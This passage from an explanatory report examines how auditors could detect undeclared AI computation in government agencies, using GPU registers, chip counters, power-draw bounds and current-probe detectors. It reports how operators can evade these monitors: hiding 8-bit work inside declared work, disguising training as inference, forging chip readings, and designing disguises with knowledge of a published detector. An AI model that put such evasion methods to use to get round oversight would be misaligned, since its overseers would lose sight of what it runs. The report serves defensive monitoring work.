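The agency's own meters won't register a rented server because it is in the vendor's building, so the auditor has to examine individual cloud accounts. A charge of $298,000 is too small to stand out in a departmental budget but may be the largest item in a single project's account, unless the vendor includes it in a broader charge.

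### False alarms

Checking every server separately means running thousands of tests, and even a good test will then produce many false alarms. Suppose a department has 5,000 servers and one of them runs a hidden model. The auditor's detector flags the hidden server 95% of the time, and its false-alarm rate on the others is 1%. On average it will flag 4,999 × 0.01, or about 50, of the declared servers. The chance that any particular flagged server is the hidden one is:

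0.95 / (0.95 + 49.99) ≈ 1.9%

About 53 out of every 54 alarms are therefore false, even though the detector classifies 99% of declared servers correctly. Counting the alarms wouldn't reveal a hidden server either, because one would raise the expected number only from about 50 to 51, and the number varies by about 7 by chance.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.02% for half of all alarms to be correct. A second detector with the same error rates would also help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Requiring both detectors to flag a server would leave about half a false alarm on average, and a server flagged by both would have a 64% chance of being the hidden one. In practice the mistakes are likely to overlap, because a weather simulation that resembles AI in one kind of reading may resemble it in another.

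Whether 50 false alarms are too many depends on how often the auditor runs the test. At two hours each, investigating them takes 100 hours, which is reasonable for an annual audit. If the detector ran every day and made new mistakes each time, it would produce about 18,000 false alarms a year, enough to occupy 18 full-time staff. Comparing flagged servers with the agency's equipment list and declared projects would remove many of them with little work.

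### Whether small deployments matter

Baker and colleagues deliberately set the threshold of their scheme at thousands of chips, so that states can oversee frontier AI without intruding on smaller activities. That threshold is sensible for a treaty about the most powerful models, because a single server can't train such a model in any useful amount of time, and inspecting every small machine in a rival country would be intolerably intrusive.

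A domestic auditor has different concerns, such as whether an agency is secretly using AI to make decisions about people, and a single server can process millions of cases a year. Lambda tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on one eight-GPU B200 server, with requests of 8,192 input tokens (about 6,000 words) and answers of 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words). The server produced 912 output tokens per second. At that rate, it could read and write assessments of about 38,000 case files of that length a day, or 14 million a year. Lambda used random text, so the test measured speed, not how good the assessments would be.

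The model's output is likely to be good enough for an agency to act on. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked 13th overall and first among open-weight models on a leaderboard based on more than 17,500 real sessions in which users gave it long tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, it scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Sixty-four agents of that standard, working day and night, could do consequential work in an investigation or a cyber operation.

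The objection is stronger for continuous surveillance of a whole population. To read one such file every day for each of about 340 million Americans, an agency would need about 8,800 of Lambda's servers, drawing about 125 MW, which would show up on the facility's electricity bill. A more efficient model would need far fewer servers. SemiAnalysis measured about 6,100 tokens per second for Kimi K3 and 72,000 for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same type of GPU and at the same speed per user, counting both input and output. An auditor with an accurate power reading can therefore still be uncertain by a factor of ten or more about how many tokens a hidden system has processed.

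## Measuring how much computation ran

An auditor can find out whether a machine did more work than its owner declared without counting tokens. The auditor can start by counting the hours each GPU was available, which is much easier.

### A register of GPUs

A GPU register lists every GPU that an agency owns or rents, with its type, serial number, location, and the dates it entered and left service. It supplies the available hours for the balance of GPU-hours described earlier. Subtracting declared and idle hours from the available hours leaves the time that is unaccounted for.

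A server room with 64 GPUs has 560,640 GPU-hours in a year. If declared projects used 300,000 of them and the GPUs were idle for another 200,000, that leaves 60,640 GPU-hours unaccounted for, or about seven GPUs running all year.

An auditor should check the register against the machines in the room. A GPU missing from the register adds nothing to the available hours, so the account would balance even if that GPU ran a hidden model every day. The declared hours usually come from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to GPUs and logs when each job starts and ends. An idle GPU produces no job record, so the idle hours have to come from readings from the chip.

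### Why a busy chip is a poor count of operations

The usual measure is GPU utilisation, which the chip's driver software reports. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the percentage of time in the last sample period, at most one second long, during which at least one kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) was running. A reading of 0% means that the GPU was idle, but a reading of 100% means only that at least one kernel was running throughout the sample period. *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) points out that utilisation does not show how well the kernels used the chip's resources. For example, NVIDIA's H100 has 132 processing units, and a kernel that keeps one of them busy produces the same 100% reading as a kernel that keeps all of them busy.

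More detailed counters also need careful reading. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) reports how much of an H100's arithmetic capacity four language models used in their main calculations. The average was 92% of the peak rate while the models processed new prompts, and 7.9% while they generated answers for up to eight requests at a time. The chip was far from idle during generation. Its memory ran at about 64% of peak speed, and the chip spent most of its time waiting for data from memory. An hour of processing prompts could therefore involve nearly twelve times as many operations as an hour of generating answers.

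Even 7.9% is too high as a count of useful operations. For the 16-bit numbers in these tests, the H100 multiplies matrices in blocks of 64 rows, and a single request fills only one row while the model is generating text. The chip fills the other 63 with zeros, and the counter includes the operations on them. In one test the counter gave 6.9% when useful work was about 0.11% of the chip's capacity, a 64-fold difference. Serving more requests together fills more of the rows. With 32 requests, one model's reading rose from about 12% to 72%, but half of each block was still padding. Whether to count the padding depends on what the auditor wants to measure, because those multiplications used energy but produced no tokens.

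An agency's own count of its declared operations can also be badly wrong. Engineers often describe a job's efficiency by its model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the number of operations the model's design requires divided by the number the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) describe a review of clusters inside NVIDIA, where they work. Training jobs averaged an MFU of about 20% over two weeks, against the 35 to 50% that engineers consider healthy, and 80% of GPU-hours had no MFU figure at all. One job on 288 GPUs reported 54.27%, but measurements from the chips gave 25.58%. The training software had unintentionally applied a formula that did not fit the model's design and had counted about three times too many operations. If an agency made the same mistake in a declaration, its declared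 work would appear to explain far more GPU time than it did, and the excess could conceal an undeclared run.

The method that exposed this error needs no information about the model. It combines two readings from the chip:

utilisation = share of cycles with the matrix units active × (clock speed / maximum clock speed)

The matrix units are the parts of the GPU that do nearly all the arithmetic in AI. On isolated matrix multiplications, this estimate was usually within three percentage points of the true figure. It was less reliable on 608 real training jobs. The average estimate was 25.0%, against a reported 25.1%, but for about a fifth of the jobs the estimated and reported figures differed by more than ten points, partly because some of the reported figures were wrong.

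An auditor could use this method to estimate the work of a whole fleet without asking project staff for information. But the result is a percentage, and converting it to operations requires knowing the number format. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,978 trillion with 8-bit numbers, so a reading of 25% could mean either 247 trillion or 495 trillion. The readings also reach the auditor through software that the agency's administrators control, which an external meter avoids.

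### Counting chip-hours at the power supply

Baker and colleagues propose counting active chip-hours with electricity meters on the power distribution unit that feeds each server. Cameras and tamper-evident packaging would protect the meters. A meter used in this way only has to show whether the GPUs were active, which is much easier than showing what they computed. The auditor then compares the count with the hours that the declared work should have needed:

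explained chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × MFU)

Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high MFU, because an operator who ran the declared work more efficiently than assumed could use the saved hours for undeclared work. But this assumption makes an honest, inefficient operator look suspicious. Suppose an agency declares a training run of 10²³ operations on H100s, about 1% of the estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At an assumed MFU of 40%, the run accounts for about 70,000 chip-hours. If the agency achieved only the 20% that was typical inside NVIDIA, it used about 140,000, and half of the metered hours would be unexplained even though the agency hid nothing.

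To reduce such false alarms, the proposal would base the assumed MFU on what is achievable in practice and offer the operator technical help to reach it. An auditor who could re-run part of the job on the same type of GPU could also measure its efficiency directly. Efficiency is harder to estimate for inference because it depends on the mix of reading prompts and writing responses, which changes with what users ask. Baker and colleagues put the efficiency of AI chips anywhere from below 1% to around 90%.

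A more basic weakness of chip-hour counting is that it misses hidden work run on a GPU in the same hour as declared work, because the meter records one active hour and the declared job explains it. To find the hidden work, the auditor has to estimate how many operations the GPU performed, which Baker and colleagues suggest inferring from its power draw. They describe the relationship between power and operations as complex, but think researchers may be able to model it with small errors for a given type of work. The auditor would also have to allow for repeated calculations, since training software often computes a result twice to avoid storing it.

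*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives a formula for how large the error could be if the operator is trying to deceive the auditor. The formula gives the hidden-compute bound, β, which is the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading cannot rule out, expressed as a share of the GPU's capacity for declared work.

### Why one power reading fits many workloads

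The derivation begins with a simple model of a GPU's power:

P = r × F + P₀

Here F is the number of operations per second and r is the energy each one uses. P₀ is the overhead, the power the GPU draws whether or not it is doing arithmetic. If r were constant, the auditor could subtract the overhead from the meter reading and divide by r to find how much computation had run.

In practice r varies a great deal. Most of the energy for an operation goes into switching transistors, and the number switched depends on the work. Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per operation for 60 combinations of number format, data and data location on an A100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2020. It ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule).

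Number format had the largest effect. The 32-bit format, which used the most energy, used 13.5 times as much as the 8-bit format, which used the least. The values being multiplied changed the energy by a factor of 1.88, because operations on zeros flip few bits. Fetching data from more distant memory added only about 4%, although it would probably matter more in work that moves more data per operation. Energy also rises with the square of the voltage. The researchers couldn't control the voltage on their machine, so they took a likely factor of 1.5 from device physics.

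If a power meter shows a GPU drawing 150 W above its overhead, the GPU could therefore be doing 150 trillion operations per second at 1 pJ each or 75 trillion at 2 pJ each.

### The two limits on hidden work

The auditor in this analysis has an external meter that the operator cannot falsify, and knows that the declared work really ran in its declared number format. The operator controls everything else. Over some period, the GPU's total energy is:

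E = r_D × C_D + r_H × C_H + E₀

C_D and C_H are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_D and r_H are the average energy used per declared and hidden operation, and E₀ is the overhead energy.

The auditor doesn't know r_D exactly, only that it lies between r_min and r_max. The overhead also has a range, with width ΔE₀. An honest operator might have used as much as r_max × C_D plus the highest overhead, so the auditor can raise an alarm only if the total is above that. A dishonest operator has the most room if the declared work cost r_min and the overhead was at its lowest. The difference between these two cases is energy that the operator could have spent on hidden work:

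C_H ≤ [(r_max − r_min) × C_D + ΔE₀] / r_H

This is easier to use as a share of capacity. Let F_max be the GPU's peak speed in the declared format and h the share of its capacity that declared work uses. Dividing both sides by the number of operations the GPU could have done at F_max gives an energy limit of s·h + b, where:

s = (r_max − r_min) / r_H

b = ΔP₀ / (r_H × F_max)

ΔP₀ is the width of the overhead range in watts. The term s·h grows with declared work, because the auditor is uncertain how much energy each declared operation uses. The term b is present even if the GPU has no declared work.

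Hidden work also has to fit on the chip. Declared work takes up at least a share h of the time, which leaves at most 1 − h. Hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work, and γ is the ratio of the two peak speeds, so the capacity limit is (1 − h)·γ. The hidden work must satisfy both limits:

β(h) = min[s·h + b, (1 − h)·γ]

As h increases, the energy limit rises and the capacity limit falls, so β is largest where the two limits are equal, at h = (γ − b) / (s + γ).

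### The result for an A100

Kimpson and colleagues treated 16-bit numbers as the declared format and 8-bit numbers as the hidden one. Declared work used between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation, depending mainly on the data.

To measure the energy used by hidden work, the researchers ran the same amount of declared work in each of a series of ten-second periods and added increasing amounts of 8-bit work. Each extra operation used about 0.53 pJ, and they used the lower confidence limit of 0.51 pJ in the formula. This is less than the energy per declared operation, partly because the total already includes the GPU's baseline power before any hidden operation runs.

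The overhead varied with the GPU's recent history. A cold card drew 62.9 W, and a card that had just finished heavy work drew 96.2 W. Allowing for a meter error of 5% at both ends makes the range 41.2 W wide. The A100's published peak is 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit numbers, so γ is 2. The calculation is then:

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14

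b = 41.2 W / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26

h = (2 − 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 0.42

β = (1 − 0.42) × 2 ≈ 1.16

Over one hour at that level of use, the uncertainty about declared work amounts to about 143 watt-hours, and the uncertainty about overhead adds another 41. At 0.51 pJ per operation, those 184 watt-hours are enough to run about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ hidden operations, nearly three times the declared number.

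β can exceed 1 because its unit is the GPU's capacity in the declared format. The declared work leaves 58% of the hour free, and 8-bit work runs twice as fast, so the GPU could do as many hidden operations in the free time as it could do 16-bit operations in 1.16 hours. It never has to run faster than its published peak.

The bound depends heavily on how much declared work the GPU is doing:

| Share of capacity used by declared work (h) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
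|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.70 | 1.76 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

Few real jobs come close to the bottom rows, since the training jobs at NVIDIA averaged about 25% of peak. The top row is more useful to a domestic auditor. If a GPU with no declared work steadily draws more than about 101 W, it is running undeclared work. This test would quickly catch a forgotten server. Power readings are weakest against an operator who deliberately mixes hidden work with declared work on the same chips.

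The relevant value of β also depends on the type of hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues argue that somebody secretly training a leading model would almost certainly use 16-bit numbers, in which case β falls to 0.66. Inference often uses 8-bit or smaller numbers to save time and memory, so 1.16 is more relevant for an agency secretly running a finished model.

Newer GPUs may make the auditor's job harder. According to Pedersen and colleagues, NVIDIA's GB200 can in theory work four times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, which would make γ equal to 4. If the A100's energy figures also applied to the GB200, β would rise to about 1.56. This is only an illustration, because the GB200's energy figures are sure to be different.

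Neither limit includes memory, which a hidden model also needs. On the B300 server described earlier, a declared copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro leaves 743 GB free. A second copy would not fit, but a much smaller model would.

### Hidden work that passed the test

The formula sets every unknown to the value that most favors the operator, and perhaps no real program could achieve all of those values at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tried to hide work on an actual A100. They compared honest ten-second runs with runs that contained the same number of declared operations plus hidden ones. A dishonest run passed if its energy use was no more than three standard deviations above the honest average.

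The largest hidden load that passed was 0.41 of the GPU's declared-format capacity, with declared work using 21.6% of that capacity. The formula's limit for that case is 0.72. When declared work used 10% and 15% of capacity, the hidden loads were 0.19 and 0.29. The 0.41 result passed narrowly, since the highest of the repeated runs was below the alarm threshold by less than 1% of the honest average. Under the conditions of the experiment, the worst case for an A100 whose declared format the auditor can check therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

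Part of the gap exists because the formula assumes that all work runs at the published peak speed, but the researchers' own programs reached only 247 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 308 trillion with 8-bit numbers. With those speeds, the bound would be 0.91. A more skilled operator could probably get closer to the published speeds and so hide more than 0.41.

Still, 0.41 overstates how much useful AI someone could hide this way. The hidden operations in these runs used 0.54 pJ each, close to the energy used to multiply zeros, which computes nothing. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran one layer of a real language model, Pythia-6.9B, on real text with 8-bit numbers and measured at least 2.53 pJ per operation. At that rate, the energy that supported a hidden load of 0.41 would have supported only about 0.09.

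### What stronger checks would demand of an agency

An auditor who has more than a power reading can reduce β considerably. Kimpson and colleagues calculate the effect of several additions, each of which keeps the ones above it:

| What the auditor adds | Change in the formula | β |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms the declared number format | Declared work costs 1.10 to 2.19 pJ | 1.16 |
| Re-runs the declared work, knowing the GPU's clock speed | Uncertainty about its cost falls to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
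| Assumes the hidden work resembles a real language model | Hidden work costs 2.53 pJ instead of 0.51 pJ | 0.071 |
| Assumes the GPU was in use throughout | Overhead range falls from 41.2 W to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

The last two rows are assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the GPU, and they require nothing from the agency. The assumption about language models is reasonable if the auditor is looking for one, though Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that all useful computation uses as much energy as the layer they measured. With this assumption and no re-running, putting 2.53 pJ into the formula gives a β of about 0.40, which is not much worse than the 0.34 that re-running achieves without the assumption.

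Re-running the declared work demands far more. The agency would have to keep the exact version of the model and everything that went into it. Baker and colleagues list several further details that can change a model's output, and the agency would have to record or standardise them:

- the random numbers that the software used to choose its words
- the other requests in the same batch, since some models process an input differently depending on what arrives with it
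- the precision and rounding of every calculation, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result

They consider exact repetition feasible, but the agency would need to prepare for it before running the work. An auditor who asked a year later to repeat an ordinary chatbot's answers would probably find that nobody had kept the necessary records.

Those records could contain medical files, benefits claims or classified intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping them for only a few days, storing them encrypted on the agency's premises, or having the auditor choose a small random sample to keep. Storage costs roughly 0.01% as much as running a large model. Privacy is the bigger obstacle, and some AI companies let customers choose to have none of their data retained.

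The auditor would also need GPUs of the same type, outside the agency's control. This needn't be expensive if a small sample is enough, since an eight-GPU server could repeat 1% of the 140,000 GPU-hour training run in about a week. But it is important that the auditor's GPUs match the agency's. Four A100s of the same model used amounts of energy within 2 to 3% of each other, and the 0.05 pJ uncertainty in the table allows for slightly more variation than that. If the auditor had to use a different make of GPU and the uncertainty rose to 0.2 pJ, β would be about 0.54.

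Knowing the GPU's clock speed is the hardest requirement to meet. A GPU's voltage changes with its clock speed, so an auditor who re-runs the work without knowing the original speed may measure the wrong energy use. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that β would then stay at about 1, making the check almost worthless. The GPU could report its clock speed in a form that nobody can falsify, the agency could lock all its GPUs at one speed, or an antenna beside the rack might detect the speed from radio emissions. The researchers say that none of these methods is ready to use. An agency could adopt a policy of locked clocks immediately, but the auditor would still need a way to confirm that staff had followed it.

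The formula applies to one GPU, so the auditor needs a power reading for each one. Baker and colleagues note that precise readings from individual chips may require changes inside the server. A meter on the server's power cable is much easier to install, but its reading includes the power used by CPUs, fans and other parts, which the auditor would have to estimate and subtract.

For most civilian agencies, these demands are out of proportion to the benefit. An inspector general could reasonably ask for a GPU register, scheduler logs and a meter on each server, and use them to find machines that are busy without a declared reason. Asking an agency to make all its AI work exactly repeatable would be reasonable only if the inspector general already had grounds to suspect deliberate concealment.

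### How far the figures can be trusted

The energy measurements come from one GPU model, in one cluster, with one version of NVIDIA's driver. The formula should hold for other chips, but the numbers will differ. The measurements may not even cover the worst case for an A100. The researchers could not control the GPU's clock speed, which stayed within about 3% of one value while they measured declared work. An operator with full control could vary it much more, which would widen the range of energy use and might push β above 1.16.

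Kimpson and colleagues also read the energy from the GPU itself, although their argument is about an external meter. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) compared NVIDIA's built-in power readings with an external meter and tested more than 70 GPUs in all. It found errors of about 5%. On the A100 and H100, the sensor sampled power during only 25% of the running time, and one short program on an A100 produced readings from 80 W to 200 W. Kimpson and colleagues used a different reading, a running total of energy, and NVIDIA doesn't document whether it has the same gaps. They measured steady work for about 1.5 seconds at a time, which should limit the problem. An external meter would also record power-supply losses and perhaps cooling, and the extra uncertainty would increase β.

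The assumption of a perfect meter is less of a concern. In one set of the matched runs, the honest version averaged 129 W, so a constant meter error of 0.5% would be about 0.6 W, compared with a 41.2 W range in the overhead. A better meter would therefore do little to reduce β, because nearly all the uncertainty is about what the GPU used the energy for.

Trust in the declaration matters far more. Suppose an operator declares work that would use 42% of an A100's capacity but never runs it. The auditor would still allow up to 2.19 pJ per operation for that work. At 0.51 pJ per operation, that energy and the uncertain overhead could power hidden work equal to about 2.07 times the GPU's capacity in the declared format, slightly more than the chip can do even with 8-bit numbers. The GPU could therefore run only hidden work all day without raising an alarm. Any value of β means little without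 an independent check that the declared work ran, such as repeating samples of it.

It is also unclear how the bound applies to a whole data centre. If it scaled in proportion to the number of GPUs, a β of 0.059 across 1,000 A100s would leave room for 59 GPUs' worth of hidden work, or more than seven eight-GPU servers. Kimpson and colleagues give no formula for many GPUs, because the operator can choose how to divide declared work among them and each division gives a different result.

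All these calculations use only the total energy over a period. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses fluctuations in power within a period to recognise training.

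## Recognising what kind of computation ran

Two jobs can use the same energy in an hour but draw it in different patterns. A GPU training a model repeats one cycle thousands of times, while a GPU answering people's questions works in irregular bursts. An auditor who can recognise these patterns may learn what a machine was doing even when its total energy use looks normal.

### Where the patterns come from

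Each training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the GPU runs the model on a batch of examples. In the backward pass, it calculates how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. The optimiser update then changes the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this update contributes most to making training recognisable. The GPU's current dips briefly before the next step begins, probably because the GPU spends much of the update waiting for memory.

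GPUs training one model together must exchange results in every step, and they do little arithmetic while they wait. Their power draw drops by about 30% during each wait, roughly once a second, according to published measurements that Kimpson and colleagues used in their study of data-centre power. Because all the GPUs pause together, the cycle can show up in a whole building's electricity supply.

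Unlike training, inference has no backward pass or optimiser update. *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains that the GPU reads the whole prompt at once, in a short burst of high power, then writes the answer one token at a time at lower power. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) reports that writing draws roughly 50 to 60% of rated power on NVIDIA's A100 and H100, but that reading and writing draw the same power on a Cerebras chip. A power pattern found on one make of chip may therefore not hold on another.

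A busy inference service handles many requests at once, and the mix changes at every step, so its power draw has no steady rhythm. Bursts on different servers also come at different times, which partly evens out the total. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3% of the available power unused at its peaks, while inference left about 21%.

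An auditor can't distinguish training from inference just by how heavily the chip is used. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports tests of 286 configurations of inference and similar work on an H100. In 101 of them, the number of operations per byte fetched from memory fell within the range typical of training. Language models processing prompts came especially close to training. A detector therefore needs to use changes in readings over time.

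### Readings from the chip

Rahman and Tajdari built such a detector from nine readings that NVIDIA's driver software provides, including utilisation, memory use, power, temperature and clock speed. They took the readings once a second, which doesn't noticeably slow the work. Their 1,404 runs covered nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and lasted about 117 GPU-hours in total. Of the runs, 867 were training, including 421 disguised as something else, and 352 were inference. The remaining 185 were either idle GPUs or other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

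The detector is a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that each classify a recording using yes-or-no tests and then vote on the result. Given 30 seconds of readings, it correctly determined whether the GPU was training in 98.2% of cases. It detected 98.9% of training and mistook 3.06% of other work for training. It was also at least 99% accurate on a GPU model that was not among the examples it learned from, so an auditor would probably not need a new detector for every type of chip.

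At that rate, a server that did only inference would trigger about 88 false alarms a day if the auditor checked it every 30 seconds. The errors probably cluster in particular kinds of work, in which case some agencies would get hardly any false alarms and others would get them constantly.

Rahman and Tajdari tested the detector against deliberate evasion by developing 20 families of disguise over five rounds and retraining the detector after each round. It caught every disguised run when its training examples included that kind of disguise. Its detection rate for unfamiliar disguises averaged 95.2%, excluding disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the detector, for which the rate fell to between 43% and 87%. Disguised training was much easier to detect when spread over several GPUs, with detection rates of at least 99.6%.

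Rahman and Tajdari call an evader with inside knowledge of the detector a "disaster scenario for governance". *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that evaders should normally be assumed to have this knowledge, because rival states would insist on inspecting any detector used on them. The same assumption applies to a domestic audit, since Rahman and Tajdari have released their detector and anyone at an agency could study it. An inspector general could train a private version, but the agency would then find it harder to contest an alarm.

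The result also depends on genuine readings, which an administrator may be able to forge. Even a crude external meter helps. In tests on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's own readings with those of a household smart plug. The rest of the computer drew about 68 to 80 W during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 W under some of the disguises. The GPU's readings did not show this extra power.

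### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp used only an external sensor. They put a Rogowski coil around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current about 10 million times a second. The coil is a flexible loop that measures changing current through its magnetic field. Each recording lasted five seconds. The 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 open-weight language models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, along with 25 activities unrelated to AI.

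Their detector, also a random forest, sorted recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not among its examples. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The equipment could be much simpler, because nearly all the useful information was in fluctuations slower than 20,000 cycles a second. Accuracy was still 95% at about 38,000 samples a second.

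The researchers then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four kinds of disguise. They tested the detector on each kind after leaving that kind out of the examples the detector learned from. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three kinds and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip during the optimiser update raised that last figure to at least 98%. They calibrated the rule to cause no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it caused some on recordings left out of the calibration.

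Disguising the training reduced its speed by 28 to 69%, so at the upper end the same run would take more than three times as long. An agency adapting a small model might accept that, since a job that normally takes a day would still finish within a week. The slowdown is a much stronger deterrent for a training run that already occupies thousands of GPUs for months.

In Gargiulo and Kulp's "inference" recordings, on which the 97% figure relies, the models only read prompts and never wrote answers. A chatbot usually spends most of its time on a request writing the answer, so the study doesn't show how well the probe would recognise an ordinary chatbot.

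### The electricity supply of a building

Putting a probe on every GPU would give an inspector general a lot of equipment to install and guard. Kimpson and colleagues instead tried to detect training from one meter on a whole facility's electricity supply. The signal to look for at that level is the once-a-second rhythm of many GPUs working and pausing together.

The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or one slow component delays the others, which defeats a simple search for a fixed frequency. In their simulations, a modest drift cut the detection rate of one such search from 98% to 59%. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar that follows a moving signal. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then searches for the path through the frames with the highest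 score:

V = max [ΣL − λ × Σ|Δk|] / N

L is the logarithm of the fluctuation's strength at the path's frequency, relative to the median for that frame. Δk is the number of frequency steps the path moves between consecutive frames, λ is a penalty for moving (set to 1), and N is the number of frames. A training run scores highly because one slowly moving path stays on a strong signal. Ordinary inference has strong fluctuations too, but they jump between frequencies.

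The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so it would not work with a billing meter that stores one total every 15 minutes.

Of the eight kinds of disguise that the researchers tested, only one seriously reduced detection. In its strongest form it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. But a long run gives the auditor many chances. For each period, the researchers calculated p, roughly the proportion of training-free periods that score at least as high, and converted it into a measure of evidence:

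e = 1 / (2√p)

The test multiplied these values together and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A period with p = 0.01 contributes a factor of 5, so five in a row are enough. A typical innocent period, with p = 0.5, contributes about 0.7 and lowers the product. Within a day, the test caught 87% of the best-disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In experiments with a small model, the disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same training result by 93%. Another form of the disguise increased it by 267% and still failed to hide any run for longer than six hours.

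All the power readings in this study are simulated. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements, but the researchers devised the inference part themselves and have not checked it against a real facility. The hidden run usually made up 90% of the load, and never less than about 20%. One server in a 5 MW data centre is about 0.3% of the load, and these results give no reason to expect the method would find it.

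Ordinary work can also set off this kind of detector. In a separate simulation, Kimpson and colleagues tested three detectors on five loads that trained no model, including a repetitive non-AI program and inference with requests arriving at regular intervals. All three detectors labelled each load as training at least 97% of the time. A benefits office that processes claims in identical batches overnight could plausibly cause the same mistake.

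### Hidden inference

An agency with an undeclared AI system would probably download or rent a finished model and use it for inference. These detectors all treat inference as permitted work, so even a perfect training detector would never raise an alarm if an agency secretly ran Kimi K3.1 Pro on a single eight-GPU server. The accuracy figures of 96 to 98% therefore do not measure the chance of finding such a server.

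Training detectors still have some use in government, because an agency may fine-tune a finished model by training it further on the agency's own records. This leaves the same kind of pattern as other training. But fine-tuning might take a few hours and the model might then run for years, so an auditor would have to be monitoring during those hours to detect it.

Detectors that first separate AI from other work are more promising where an agency has declared no AI on a machine. If the machine is supposed to run weather simulations, any sign of a language model is a discrepancy, and the auditor doesn't need to know whether the model is training or answering questions. Rahman and Tajdari's examples included 264 runs of language-model inference, with models as large as DeepSeek's R1. But they did not test a model serving many users at once, as a deployed chatbot normally would.

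None of this helps on a machine that already runs declared AI, where the auditor needs to know whether the inference that ran was what the agency declared.

### Checking against declared work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method for detecting undeclared work. Its detector learns only from recordings of work that the operator has declared, called the reference, and flags anything that looks different. In principle, both hidden inference and hidden training could trigger it. A trained classifier, by contrast, learns from labelled examples of permitted and forbidden work and flags recordings that resemble the forbidden kind.

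The study used 23.4 hours of recordings from a current probe on one H200 GPU. The declared work consisted of a small language model writing text, the same model reading prompts, and the GPU sitting idle. The detector scored each five-second window on how unusual it was compared with that work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of declared work. The monitor raised an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows were above the threshold, so that a single odd window would not trigger one.

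On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden within declared inference. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was three seconds. None of the disguises was designed to evade this monitor, and the test did not include the kind that worked best against the other detectors.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was busy for only 28 minutes of that time, and there were no false alarms during those minutes. Because the test was so short, the true rate while the GPU is busy could be as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day, which would make an audit unworkable. Much longer recordings of a working service are needed to find out whether the true rate is close to that.

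Trained classifiers in the same study did well when their training examples included the declared work, but were much less predictable when it was missing, even on the same GPU. One classifier, trained on separate recordings made on that GPU with the same probe, flagged only 0.6% of the windows in one hidden training run but all of the declared prompt reading. Kimpson also rebuilt two detectors from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings and applied them to the new ones. The detector built without examples of disguise missed the same hidden run entirely. The one built with those examples caught it, but also labelled every window of declared prompt reading as training. Differences in measuring equipment may explain some of these two detectors' errors. An auditor who brought a ready-made classifier to an agency would have the same difficulty, and would not know beforehand which kind of error to expect.

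### Loud and silent failures

A check against declared work can only be as reliable as its reference recordings. The detector learns what declared work looks like from one set, and a second set determines the alarm threshold. Kimpson tested the effect of changing each set.

| Reference | Hidden training | Declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes caught | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
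| Idle and prompt reading missing from both parts | Alarm already on at the start of 164 episodes | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| The same, but with idle recordings used to set the threshold | All 188 episodes missed | No false alarms | Silent |

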